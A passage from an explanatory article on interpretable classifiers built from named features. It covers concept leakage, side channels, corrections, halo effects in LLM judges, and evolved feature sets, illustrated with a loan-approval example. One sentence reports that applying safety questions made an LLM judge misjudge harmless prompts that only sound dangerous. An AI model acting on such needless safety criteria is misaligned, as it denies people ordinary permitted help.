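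Kalampalikis and colleagues kept probabilities without exceeding the ceiling by letting each feature affect only the classes it is relevant to. The "T-shirt" score, for example, depends on "top" and is unaffected by decimals in the "shoes" feature. Accuracy on the clothing pictures fell to 57.3%. This method would help a lender less, because a loan has only two outcomes and every evaluator is relevant to both.

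Almudévar and colleagues added a penalty on the features themselves. For a yes/no feature, they set a target of 3 for yes and −3 for no, and penalised the squared distance between the evaluator's raw output and its target. All birds with striped wings should then get the same number, whatever their species. This is a form of information bottleneck, a method that limits how much a network's internal values retain about the input. The penalty removed all the leakage on MPI3D, but on CIFAR-10 leakage only fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard on more varied images.

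Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tried another information-bottleneck penalty, with better results. They used an impurity score that rises when one feature's output predicts other features better than the true labels would. On bird photographs, the score fell from 4.69 to 2.00, and the share of birds identified correctly rose from 70.8% to 72.6%.

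This conflicts less with the MPI3D results than it seems to. The impurity score measures what features reveal about other listed features, so a model's score could improve while the model still leaks unlisted information about the species. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the features, impurity rose to 16.29, and the penalty lowered it only to 13.23. They also found that in some cases models with the penalty retained more information about the input than models without it. The penalty is meant to reduce that information, so it may be helping for some other reason.

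### Names that make no difference

If an evaluator's name matters, replacing it with nonsense should make the system perform worse. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, using systems that don't need human labels because a model trained on images and text scores how well each picture matches each evaluator's name. They replaced sensible names with terms from Roman law, then with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". The systems still classified over 85% of pictures correctly on a task with 100 classes.

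In many of these systems, the first stage multiplies the network's internal values for an image, f(x), by a matrix W₁ to get the features, and the second stage multiplies the features by W₂ to get the classes. The result is W₂W₁f(x), so the two stages together are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, W₂W₁. With enough features, training can find a W₂ that makes this product as good as a classifier that maps f(x) directly to the classes, whatever the features are named.

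When Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the first stage, the two matrices no longer merged, and using irrelevant names lowered accuracy by about 25 points. That is a clear improvement, but accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Together, the scores for thousands of meaningless strings probably describe a picture well enough to classify it.

Someone reading the explanations might not notice any of this. The scores do correlate with the names, so when the names are sensible, the features that contribute most to a class often look appropriate.

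### The case for leaving some leakage in

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks most researchers in this area are wrong to treat leakage as a defect, because real feature lists are nearly always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody thought to list scales, and no developer can foresee every feature that will matter. If a model that doesn't leak is inaccurate, people will use an accurate one that does, or go back to a black box.

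His proposal is to allow "benign" leakage, which has to meet two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where X is the input and R is the part of the model's internal features that holds the extra information. In words, R should contain everything in the input that bears on the answer and isn't already in the listed features C. The other condition, localisation, is that what the model uses about a listed feature sits in the part that a person overwrites when correcting it. Otherwise an old, wrong value could survive the correction somewhere else.

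To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training term that measures the error in the final answer after every listed feature has been set to its true value. The second stage therefore has to learn to use true values along with the extra information. He tested it on bird photographs with only 22 listed features. One model had 500 unnamed units beside those features, and the other, trained independently, had none.

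The model with unnamed units identified 73.3% of birds, and the strict one identified 47.6%. It predicted the listed features about as well as the strict model, and correcting those features improved its identifications more. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five features with the largest weights in each model for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, while two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. He argues that if people call the strict model interpretable, they have no clear grounds for withholding that label from the leaky one.

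This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks leakage always ruins corrections. I(Y; X | C) is also a useful way to state the problem, since it is exactly the information that a strict model can't use. The argument about weights is less convincing, because the 500 unnamed units may each have a small weight but together they change many of the answers. The accuracy gap of nearly 26 points means that the two models disagree on at least a quarter of the birds, and those units are the obvious reason.

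Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete list of features can't fully explain even a strict model's predictions. That seems wrong when an applicant asks why they were refused. A strict model with a simple aggregator may make a worse decision, but its listed features account for all of it. If a lender added 500 unnamed units, the officer could tell a refused applicant about the missed payment but wouldn't know whether it was the reason.

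Extra information also doesn't always make up for a missing feature. In the robot pictures from *Measuring What Matters*, some robots had kinds of feet that were missing from both the training data and the feature list. A simple classifier trained on these robots could recover their foot shape from one leaky model's features 99% of the time, while a classifier trained on the familiar kinds of feet was right between 30% and 90% of the time. The model's second stage had never learned to use the leaked information in this form.

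### Corrections that make the decision worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, identifies the main weakness in his proposal. It proves that leakage can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions while correcting a feature still makes the answers arbitrarily worse.

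The lender's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator wrongly detects missed payments on statements from one bank, and training has produced an unnamed unit that cancels the 2-point penalty by adding 2 points for that bank's customers. An applicant with no stable income and no long credit history should score −1. The penalty and the added points cancel, so the score is correct: −1 − 2 + 2 = −1. Then a loan officer notices the false missed payment and correctly removes it. The unnamed unit still adds its 2 points, so the score rises to 1, the probability of repayment becomes 0.73, and the lender approves a loan it should have refused.

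Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term covers only the case where someone corrects every feature. In practice, a loan officer or radiologist will correct two or three. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird features and corrected the features one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra term, correcting all 50 features improved the answers slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

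They then added a second term that penalises the model during training whenever another correction increases the error. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% counts any increase, however small, so it sounds worse than it is. The worst increase averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that correcting every feature did in models trained with neither term. With both terms it was 0.0004. The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Still, harm was greater when the listed features left out more of what mattered for the task, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage. A lender that took his advice would at least need to test corrections a few at a time, as its staff would make them.

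### Halo effects in language-model judges

A prompted language model has not been trained on the lender's outcomes, so there is no particular reason to expect the decimals of its scores to encode the final answer. But it can still fail to measure what it is named for because of what psychologists call a halo effect. Teachers who like an essay, for example, tend to mark its grammar, structure and argument all a little higher than each deserves. Each score then carries extra information about the other features.

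In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo effects in 12 language models, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The main test used 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies, each worth up to 200 points.

Good essays are usually good in several ways at once, so correlated scores don't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli first estimated each essay's quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, and used these to predict each score. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one. If a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted for grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted for argument, the residuals are correlated. The correlation averaged .264 across the judges, where 0 means no halo effect and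 1 means the residuals are perfectly correlated. It ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

It is unclear whether this is worse than human marking. Sunkavalli's planned comparison was with trained raters of English essays, whose residuals had correlations of .00 to .07 on one set of essays and .26 on another. This suggested the models were as bad as people or worse, but the essays and scoring criteria were different. Sunkavalli therefore had the models score the English essays too, and analysed their scores together with the human raters'. The models' median correlation was .19 on one set and .37 on the other, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second.

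The halo effect in the same people's scores went from almost none to large when the method of calculation changed. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing such figures between studies. A figure like .264 is therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how much halo there is.

Scoring each competency in its own call helped. When six of the cheaper models did this instead of scoring all five competencies at once, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six models. This test wasn't part of the original plan, but it supports Ought's advice to keep the steps separate. It also suggests a limit to that advice, because each call still included the whole essay, from which a model can form an overall impression.

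#### The same name on different scales

The judges also differed in severity. On the 1,000-point total, Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between .47 and .56, so someone who chose a judge by correlation alone would miss this difference. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points on the same essays. Newer models have since replaced these, but later updates could shift scores too. A lender whose aggregator requires an income-stability score of at least 0.6 could start refusing more people because a supplier updated a model, even if every name, question and weight stayed the same.

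Some of this error is easy to correct. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harsher judges wrongly failed 56% of the essays. Sunkavalli calculated the judge's average error on 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it from the judge's scores on the rest. The judge then wrongly failed 10% of the essays, but it now wrongly passed another 16%. The adjustment corrects the judge's average error without making it better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones.

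### Testing an evaluator against its name

A lender can test whether its income-stability evaluator measures income stability by checking its accuracy on applicants with stable incomes who defaulted and applicants with unstable incomes who repaid. If the evaluator is much less accurate for these two groups than for other applicants, it is probably tracking repayment. A random sample of labelled applicants is a weak test because most people with stable incomes also repay their loans, so an evaluator that had drifted towards predicting repayment would still do well.

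The lender can also look for leakage by taking only the applicants whom clerks marked as stable and checking whether their scores still predict repayment or postcode. If they do, the scores contain information that the label doesn't. This might be a finer measure of stability. To find out, clerks could compare pairs of these applicants without seeing the scores and say whose income is steadier. If their choices match the scores, the extra information is about stability.

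Editing the documents gives better evidence than comparing different people, who always differ in more than one way. The lender could take a real bank statement and change only the timing of the salary, making it irregular, which should lower the score. Changing the bank's logo, the applicant's name or the employer, while keeping the pattern of payments, should leave the score about the same. This works even for questions with no labels, as long as people agree on which edits ought to matter.

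For a subjective question, a test can show at most that the evaluator disagrees with people no more than they disagree with one another, not that it is right. A lender that wants more than this has to substitute a narrower question, such as whether a salary arrived in each of the past 12 months, which is easier to check but not quite what the lender wanted to know.

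## What accuracy is lost by deciding through named features

A lender that asks only whether a salary arrived in each of the past 12 months can't use anything else the bank statements show about an applicant's income. This limits how accurate its decisions can be, whatever weights it uses.

### The ceiling set by the answers

Suppose 100 applicants all have a stable income, a long credit history and no missed payments, and 70 of them repay. The aggregator receives the same three answers for all 100, so it cannot tell them apart. Approving everyone gets 70 decisions right, approving 70 applicants at random gets about 58 right, and refusing everyone gets 30 right.

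In general, the best possible accuracy is

Σ P(c) × max(P(repays | c), P(defaults | c))

where the sum runs over every combination of answers c, and P(c) is the share of applicants with that combination.

Knowing one more fact about each applicant may raise the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants earn a fixed salary, and 54 of them repay, while the other 40 live on commission, and 16 of them repay. A lender that knows how each applicant is paid can approve the salaried group and refuse the commission group, which gets 54 + 24 = 78 decisions right. But if 45 of the salaried applicants and 25 of those on commission repay, most people in both groups repay, so the best rule is still to approve everyone, which gets 70 right. In that case, knowing how applicants are paid would improve the lender's estimate of each person's risk but wouldn't change any decisions.

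Information theory has a general version of this limit, called the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here X is the application, g(X) is the list of answers, Y is whether the applicant repays, and I is mutual information, as in the definition of leakage. In plain terms, nothing an evaluator does to an application can add information about repayment that the application didn't contain. The same is true of ordinary hidden layers. The difference is that end-to-end training pushes hidden layers to keep whatever helps to predict repayment, while a named evaluator is supposed to keep only what its question asks for. (If it leaks, the system can score above the ceiling for the true features.)

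The inequality describes the best possible rule, which a lender would need unlimited data to be sure of finding. With a few hundred past loans, a system that starts with less information may make better decisions because it has less to learn.

### A rule that is too simple for its features

Accuracy can also suffer when the features contain all the necessary information but the aggregator can't combine them properly. Suppose a lender wants to flag applications that don't match the tax records. One evaluator checks whether the application mentions a second job, and another checks whether the tax records show one. The two sources conflict when exactly one answer is yes, which is the XOR function again.

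No weighted sum can flag both mismatches without also flagging a match. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, flagging the two mismatches requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Not flagging the two matches requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so a linear rule gets at most three of the four combinations right.

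Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, illustrate this problem with XOR and test a harder case, adding two handwritten digits. The named features identify both digits, so they are enough to determine the sum. Models with a neural network as the aggregator reached high accuracy from the features alone, but models with a linear aggregator were very inaccurate unless they could also use unnamed information.

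An easier solution is for the lender to add a third evaluator that checks whether the two documents agree. This keeps the rule simple by moving the difficult step into that evaluator.

### The gap on image tasks

Tapli and colleagues, who had found that nonsense names made little difference to some bottleneck models, also compared the accuracy of their improved version with that of a direct classifier that used the same image network. On 100 object classes, the direct classifier scored 91.3% and the bottleneck model 82.3%. On photographs of 365 kinds of place, the scores were 47.3% and 33.6%.

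They then used distillation, training the bottleneck's second stage to imitate the direct classifier's scores as well as predict the labels. This raised accuracy to 85.5% on objects and 35.4% on places. Distillation can help the second stage make better use of the features, though it can't add information to them.

Changing the model that scores how well each picture matches each feature raised accuracy more. With the same image network, accuracy on objects was 85.6% with one scoring model and 90.1% with another, close to the direct classifier. With the strongest image network, the best bottleneck model reached 96.1% and the direct classifier 96.6%.

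If the list of features stayed the same, features missing from the list can't have caused most of the original gap. Either the better model for scoring features measured them more accurately, or its scores leaked more unlisted information. Tapli and colleagues say their distilled models still need to be checked for leakage, so the half-point gap may understate the accuracy lost by deciding through named features.

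### Why a simple rule can beat an expert

The best-known evidence for deciding through a few features predates all of these models. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared experts' overall judgements with weighted sums of the facts available to them. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit past outcomes as well as possible, and "improper" if they were set in any other way. The simplest improper model puts every fact on the same scale and weights them all equally, adding those that predict a higher outcome and subtracting those that predict a lower one.

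The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The "model of the judge" is a linear rule fitted to the judge's past judgements. The last column gives the results of using the fitted weights on new cases.

| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
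| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of students at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Weighting the facts equally beat the average judge every time. A model of the judge also did better than the judge, presumably because it applied the judge's policy more consistently. But random weights with the correct signs did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' sense of how much each fact mattered added little.

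Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a linear model of the coded features did predict survival. A system of named evaluators divides the work similarly, with the evaluators scoring features and a separate step combining the scores.

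In another of his examples, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average. Using a single ratio, assets to liabilities, gave the right answer 80% of the time, and only nine of the officers did better.

#### When equal weights are enough

Weights often matter less than people expect. If two features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, a rule that counts the first twice as much as the second has a correlation of 0.8 with a rule that counts the second twice as much as the first. Fitting weights to a small sample can therefore do more harm than good, because the weights partly reflect accidents of the sample. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 past cases per feature before they beat equal ones. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients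 per score, and the fitted weights did beat equal ones. By this rule of thumb, a lender with three evaluators would need only 45 to 60 past loans, but one with 105 questions would need about 1,600 to 2,100.

The ellipse experiment shows that a sum can predict well even when the true relationship isn't a sum. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A sum of the three still had a correlation of .97 with the value, because more of any one of them always raised it. In the tax-record example, a sum fails because a second job on the application is a good sign if the records show one and a bad sign if they don't. Before adopting a linear rule, a lender should therefore check whether any answer is a good sign for some applicants and a bad sign for others.

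These results compare simple rules with people, not with neural networks, and a trained network's output doesn't vary from day to day as a loan officer's judgment does. The correlations were also low. Equal weights explained only about 23% of the variation in the Oregon ratings, although Dawes doubted that much of the rest was predictable.

### Ten questions that a language model writes and revises

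Dawes relied on experts to choose the features. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, gave that job to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and let it learn from its mistakes. Their system works in four steps:

1. Generation: the model reads a description of the task and some labelled examples, and writes ten yes/no features.
2. Scoring: the model answers all ten for each training example, and logistic regression fits a weight to each feature. The system measures accuracy by repeatedly fitting the weights on four fifths of the training examples and testing them on the rest.
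3. Ablation: the system removes each feature in turn and records how much the accuracy changes. It marks the features as essential, useful or unnecessary.
4. Replacement: the model sees these marks, the classes that the system confused and how often each feature occurs in each class. It keeps the strongest features and writes new ones to replace the weak ones.

The new set of ten replaces the best so far if it scores higher. Otherwise, the system shows the rejected set to the model in the next round so that the model doesn't propose it again. The search ran for 15 rounds, though most of the improvement came early.

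On comments labelled by emotion, for example, the model dropped a feature for exclamation marks, which appeared with several emotions, and added one for concrete threats, which indicated anger. The model did automatically what the clinical team had done by hand with its brain-injury questions, but nobody checked whether the model's new features made sense.

The table gives the percentage of test cases each method classified correctly. The direct classifier is the same language model, asked for the answer in one step. "Word counts" is a linear model based on how often each word appears.

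| Task | Word counts | First ten features | Evolved features | Direct classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, four topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotions, seven classes | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk, two classes | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The news result is the clearest sign of lost information. The direct classifier scored 8.4 points higher than the feature classifier, even though only the feature classifier was trained on labelled articles. Ten yes/no answers allow 1,024 combinations, far more than four topics require, so either the questions were the wrong ones or the model answered them wrongly. Evolving the questions made the result slightly worse.

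The difference for emotions is too small to tell which method is more accurate. Each test set had only 100 comments, so the 2.3-point difference is about two comments per test, and the direct classifier's score varied by more than that between the three tests.

The feature classifier's 18-point lead on credit risk is too large to be explained by small test sets, but it mostly reflects a failure of the direct classifier. Half of the applicants in the test were at risk of default, and the direct classifier put 77% to 85% of them in that class. It recognised only 14% to 26% of the safe ones. It had no labelled examples to correct this bias, while the feature classifier had about 400. A fairer comparison would have given the direct classifier some examples too, or at least adjusted its threshold.

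The credit features are easy to understand. The one with the largest weight was whether the applicant was using more than 40% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The next was whether they had fewer than 15 satisfactory credit accounts. A loan officer could check both against a credit report.

Butler and colleagues converted the credit data into text from a table of numbers, and most of the evolved features are thresholds on that table's columns. A few lines of ordinary code could compute them without the risk of a language model misreading a number. The only other trained model in the comparison was the word-count model, which handles numbers poorly because it treats each one as a word. A decision tree or neural network fitted to the original columns would have been a much stronger comparison. The data came from the FICO contest, which Rudin cites as a success for interpretable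 models. The experiment therefore shows that named features can improve the decisions of a language model that judges credit badly, but not how they compare with a good credit model.

### Separate checks and overall verdicts

A language model that judges an answer can give one overall verdict or check the answer point by point. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared these approaches on a task where a judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that omits part of the reference counts as partly supported.

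In the first design, the judge splits the candidate into claims and checks each against the reference. In the second, it uses general criteria to reach an overall verdict. In the third, it splits the reference into claims and checks whether the candidate covers them. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels on two sets of 400 answers.

| Judge | ASQA: candidate's claims | ASQA: overall | ASQA: reference's claims | TruthfulQA: candidate's claims | TruthfulQA: overall |
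|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 96.3 | 93.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – | 97.5 | 94.5 |

ASQA consists of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, and half of the candidate answers gave only some of those parts. Checking the candidate's claims scored 7.25 to 15.5 points lower than giving an overall verdict, and GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, so checking only those claims doesn't reveal what is missing. When the judge checked the reference's claims instead, it scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than with an overall verdict. The first design therefore did worse because it left out completeness, the feature that the label depended on, and not because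 it split up the judgement.

On TruthfulQA, the wrong candidate answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference. Checking the candidate's claims worked slightly better than giving an overall verdict for all four judges, though the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking claims can find a contradiction because the contradicting claim is in the candidate answer.

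The order also depends on what counts as correct. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers and accepted some that the original labels treated as incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. With the new labels, checking the candidate's claims was more accurate than an overall verdict for each of the three judges tested, by one or two answers, and checking the reference's claims was the least accurate. The sample is tiny, but a developer has to decide whether an incomplete answer is wrong before choosing what to check.

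Zhang's design also differs from a system of named evaluators. The judge did everything in one call, and the required format put the verdict before the list of claims. No visible rule calculated the verdict from the claims, and the claims may have had little influence on it.

#### Letting the answers vote

Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, built a system closer to the real design, which compares two responses to a prompt. It collects cases where a language model's overall verdict was wrong, then has the model turn them into conditional questions, such as "If the prompt asks for code, which response handles errors better?" To judge a new pair, the model picks the relevant groups of questions and answers each question with A, B or "not applicable", and the system chooses the response with more votes.

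Voting on named features was slightly less accurate than asking the same model for an overall verdict. Leaving out tied votes, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.3% by voting and 94.5% with an overall verdict, a gap small enough to be chance. Switching from an overall verdict to voting lowered Gemini Flash Lite's score from 88.0% to 82.0% and that of a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, from 69.8% to 66.3%. The full version of voting also needs about 282 calls per pair instead of one, although the strongest model did just as well with far fewer questions.

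Results varied much more between tasks than the averages suggest. On prompts a model should refuse, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 75.9% to 91.5%, because explicit questions about refusal drew attention to what mattered. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its accuracy fell by about a quarter, because the system applied irrelevant safety questions. It also did worse on code and reasoning. Lee and colleagues say this is because separate questions can't establish whether a program runs or a whole derivation is correct.

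#### Three criteria for one piece of work

Combining criteria improved accuracy in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare attempts at command-line tasks. The model scored each attempt on whether it met the requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone picked the successful attempt over a failed one 75.2% to 76.4% of the time, and the average of all three did so 78.3% of the time.

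Part of this gain may have come from running more evaluations. When Kwok and colleagues repeated the same evaluation 16 times and averaged the scores, accuracy rose from 74.7% to about 77.5% without any new criteria. They don't report testing one criterion with as many calls as the three use together. They also compare the three criteria with each other, not with a single question about whether the attempt succeeded, so the result doesn't show that separate criteria are more accurate than an overall verdict.

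Kwok and colleagues' scoring method avoids another loss of information. A judge normally reports the most likely score as a whole number, but their method averages all possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each. If the model gives 15 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4, the result is 13 rather than 15. In one case, whole-number scores on a five-point scale tied in 88 of 100 comparisons. Averaging on the same scale removed the ties and ranked the better attempt first 69 times, and a 20-point scale raised this to 77. As with CHiLL, however, a person can't easily say why an answer scored 13.

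#### Where separate questions do best

In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of scoring criteria for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that splitting instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms" models that give a single score. This is plausible for instructions, because the person who wrote them has already listed what matters. Lee and colleagues' results show that splitting a judgement into checklist items doesn't always work better.

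Separate questions do best when people can list the requirements in advance and each one counts in the same direction whatever the other answers are, as when checking whether an applicant has supplied the right documents. They also have an advantage when there are few past outcomes to learn from, or when overall judgements are erratic or biased, as with the credit classifier. They do worst when the outcome depends on how the parts fit together or on facts that nobody thought to list. Judging whether a new business will succeed is closer to this kind of task, though overall judgements of that may not be good either.

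### A side channel around the features

Developers who don't want to accept the ceiling can let some unnamed information bypass the evaluators. This route is called a side channel, and it changes the formula from y = f(g(x)) to

y = f(g(x), z(x))

where z(x) is a set of learned values with no names. The 500 unnamed units that Espinosa Zarlenga added to a bird classifier were a side channel. With a large enough one, the system can in principle match an end-to-end network, however poor the named features are.

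The cost becomes clear if a lender adds a side channel z to its earlier formula:

score = −1 + 1.5 × (stable income) + 1.0 × (long credit history) − 2.0 × (missed payment) + z

An applicant with a stable income, no long credit history and no missed payments would score 0.5 without z, and the lender would approve the loan. If z is −0.8, the score drops to −0.3 and the lender refuses. Nobody can tell the applicant what the −0.8 stands for, and another applicant with the same answers may have got the loan.

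#### Measuring how much the system relies on it

Debot and Marra propose a simple measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score. It is the share of decisions that stay the same after someone switches off the side channel, for instance by replacing its values with ones that don't depend on the input. If 120 of 1,000 loan decisions change, the score is 88%. Their formula gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for 1,000 cases, though they give two in their own example.

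In these experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even in the digit-adding task, where some of the models could have got the answer from the named features alone. Training for accuracy alone doesn't favor named features over unnamed ones if both reduce the error, so a developer can't assume that the side channel carries only information missing from the named features.

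The remedy is to penalise the difference between the system's predictions with and without the side channel. Debot and Marra tried this with a linear model that judged whether celebrities in photographs were young. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units. Adding it shifted the largest weights to named features such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The trade-off between accuracy and reliance on the side channel was much worse for linear models on the digit task, which needed the side channel.

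Kalampalikis and colleagues instead switch off the whole side channel at random during training so that the model learns to work without it. In their tests, the side channel then helped mainly with classes that the named features couldn't distinguish. They also point out that correcting a feature leaves the side channel unchanged, so the original mistake may remain there.

A larger side channel makes a model less responsive to corrections. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with 20 side-channel units still responded when people corrected its feature values. With 500 units, correcting more features barely changed its accuracy, unless training had included a term that rewards the model for using corrections.

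A lender could limit the damage by computing each decision with and without the side channel. If the two decisions match, the officer can give the named answers as sufficient grounds. If they differ, a person could review the application and look for the fact that the evaluators missed. When the same fact keeps turning up, the lender can add a question about it, which raises the accuracy that named answers alone can reach.

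## How errors pass from one stage to the next

Each question a lender adds produces another answer that can be wrong. The amount of harm depends on how the system combines the wrong answer with the others.

### Chains, votes and weighted sums

If a system's result is right only when all ten of its steps are right, and each step is independently right 95% of the time, the result is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get the result right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time. NeuroMAS's efficiency theorem assumed that mistakes don't snowball. This chain satisfies that assumption because its error rate of about 40% is below 50%, the sum of the ten steps' error rates.

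Real chains do better than this if later steps catch earlier mistakes, and worse if parts that work well alone fail when combined. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and found that agents that do well on parts of a task don't reliably succeed at the whole task.

Voting has the opposite effect. Suppose five evaluators answer the same question, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

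10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

Most of this gain disappears if the evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose that 8% of bank statements have an odd layout that misleads all five, and that each evaluator independently makes mistakes on about another 2%. Each is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only 92% of the time.

In a weighted sum, a wrong answer changes the decision only if its weight is enough to move the score across the threshold. In the earlier loan example, removing the false missed payment reversed the refusal. If the long credit history had been the mistake instead, correcting it would have lowered the score from −0.5 to −1.5, and the lender would still have refused.

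The lender's formula approves exactly those applicants who have a stable income and no missed payment, so credit history never changes a decision. Even if the credit-history evaluator were wrong about everyone, the same people would get loans, although the estimated probabilities of repayment would be off.

The other two evaluators do matter. The table shows how often their errors change the decision if each is right 95% of the time.

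| True answers | Correct decision | Wrong if mistakes are independent | Wrong if mistakes always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, no missed payment | Approve | 9.75% | 5% |
| Unstable income, no missed payment | Refuse | 4.75% | 0% |
| Stable income, missed payment | Refuse | 4.75% | 0% |
| Unstable income, missed payment | Refuse | 0.25% | 5% |

If the two evaluators make mistakes independently, the applicants who deserve a loan are the most likely to get the wrong decision, because either mistake is enough to refuse them. If the mistakes always coincide, perhaps because both evaluators misread the same statement, most groups get the right decision more often, because two wrong answers often still produce it. But the riskiest applicants become 20 times more likely to get a loan.

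### Training on true answers or on predicted ones

An aggregator can also fail if it was trained on more reliable answers than it now receives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants have missed a payment, and 40% of those 100 repay their loans, compared with 80% of everyone else. The evaluator for missed payments flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags 60 people who never missed one. It is right about 93% of the applicants, yet 84 of the 150 people it flags (56%) will repay, while an aggregator trained on correct answers would have learned to predict 40%.

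An aggregator trained on the true features estimates that someone with a missed payment has a 40% chance of repaying, so it refuses all 150 flagged applicants and gets 66 decisions right. An aggregator trained on the evaluator's own answers estimates that a flagged applicant has a 56% chance, so it approves all 150 and gets 84 right.

An aggregator trained on the evaluator's answers can respond too weakly when a person corrects them. If a loan officer checks the records and confirms a missed payment, the applicant's chance of repaying is 40%, but this aggregator still puts it at 56% and approves the loan. This is why Koh's independently trained model responded best to corrections. A lender that improves its evaluator would also have to refit the aggregator's weights.

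Passing on probabilities avoids some of this. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 1 to 30 of the flagged applicants, all of whom did miss a payment, and 0.5 to the other 120, half of whom did. The 30 have a 40% chance of repaying. For the 120, the aggregator can average the two known rates, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. It refuses the 30 and approves the 120, which gets 90 decisions right, and it can do this with weights learned from true features. (A logistic formula gives 62% instead of 60%, because it averages scores and not probabilities.)

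This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about half of the applicants who get 0.5 did miss a payment. If an overconfident evaluator gave all 150 applicants 0.95, the aggregator would refuse them all, as it did with yes/no answers. Probabilities also make leakage easier.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

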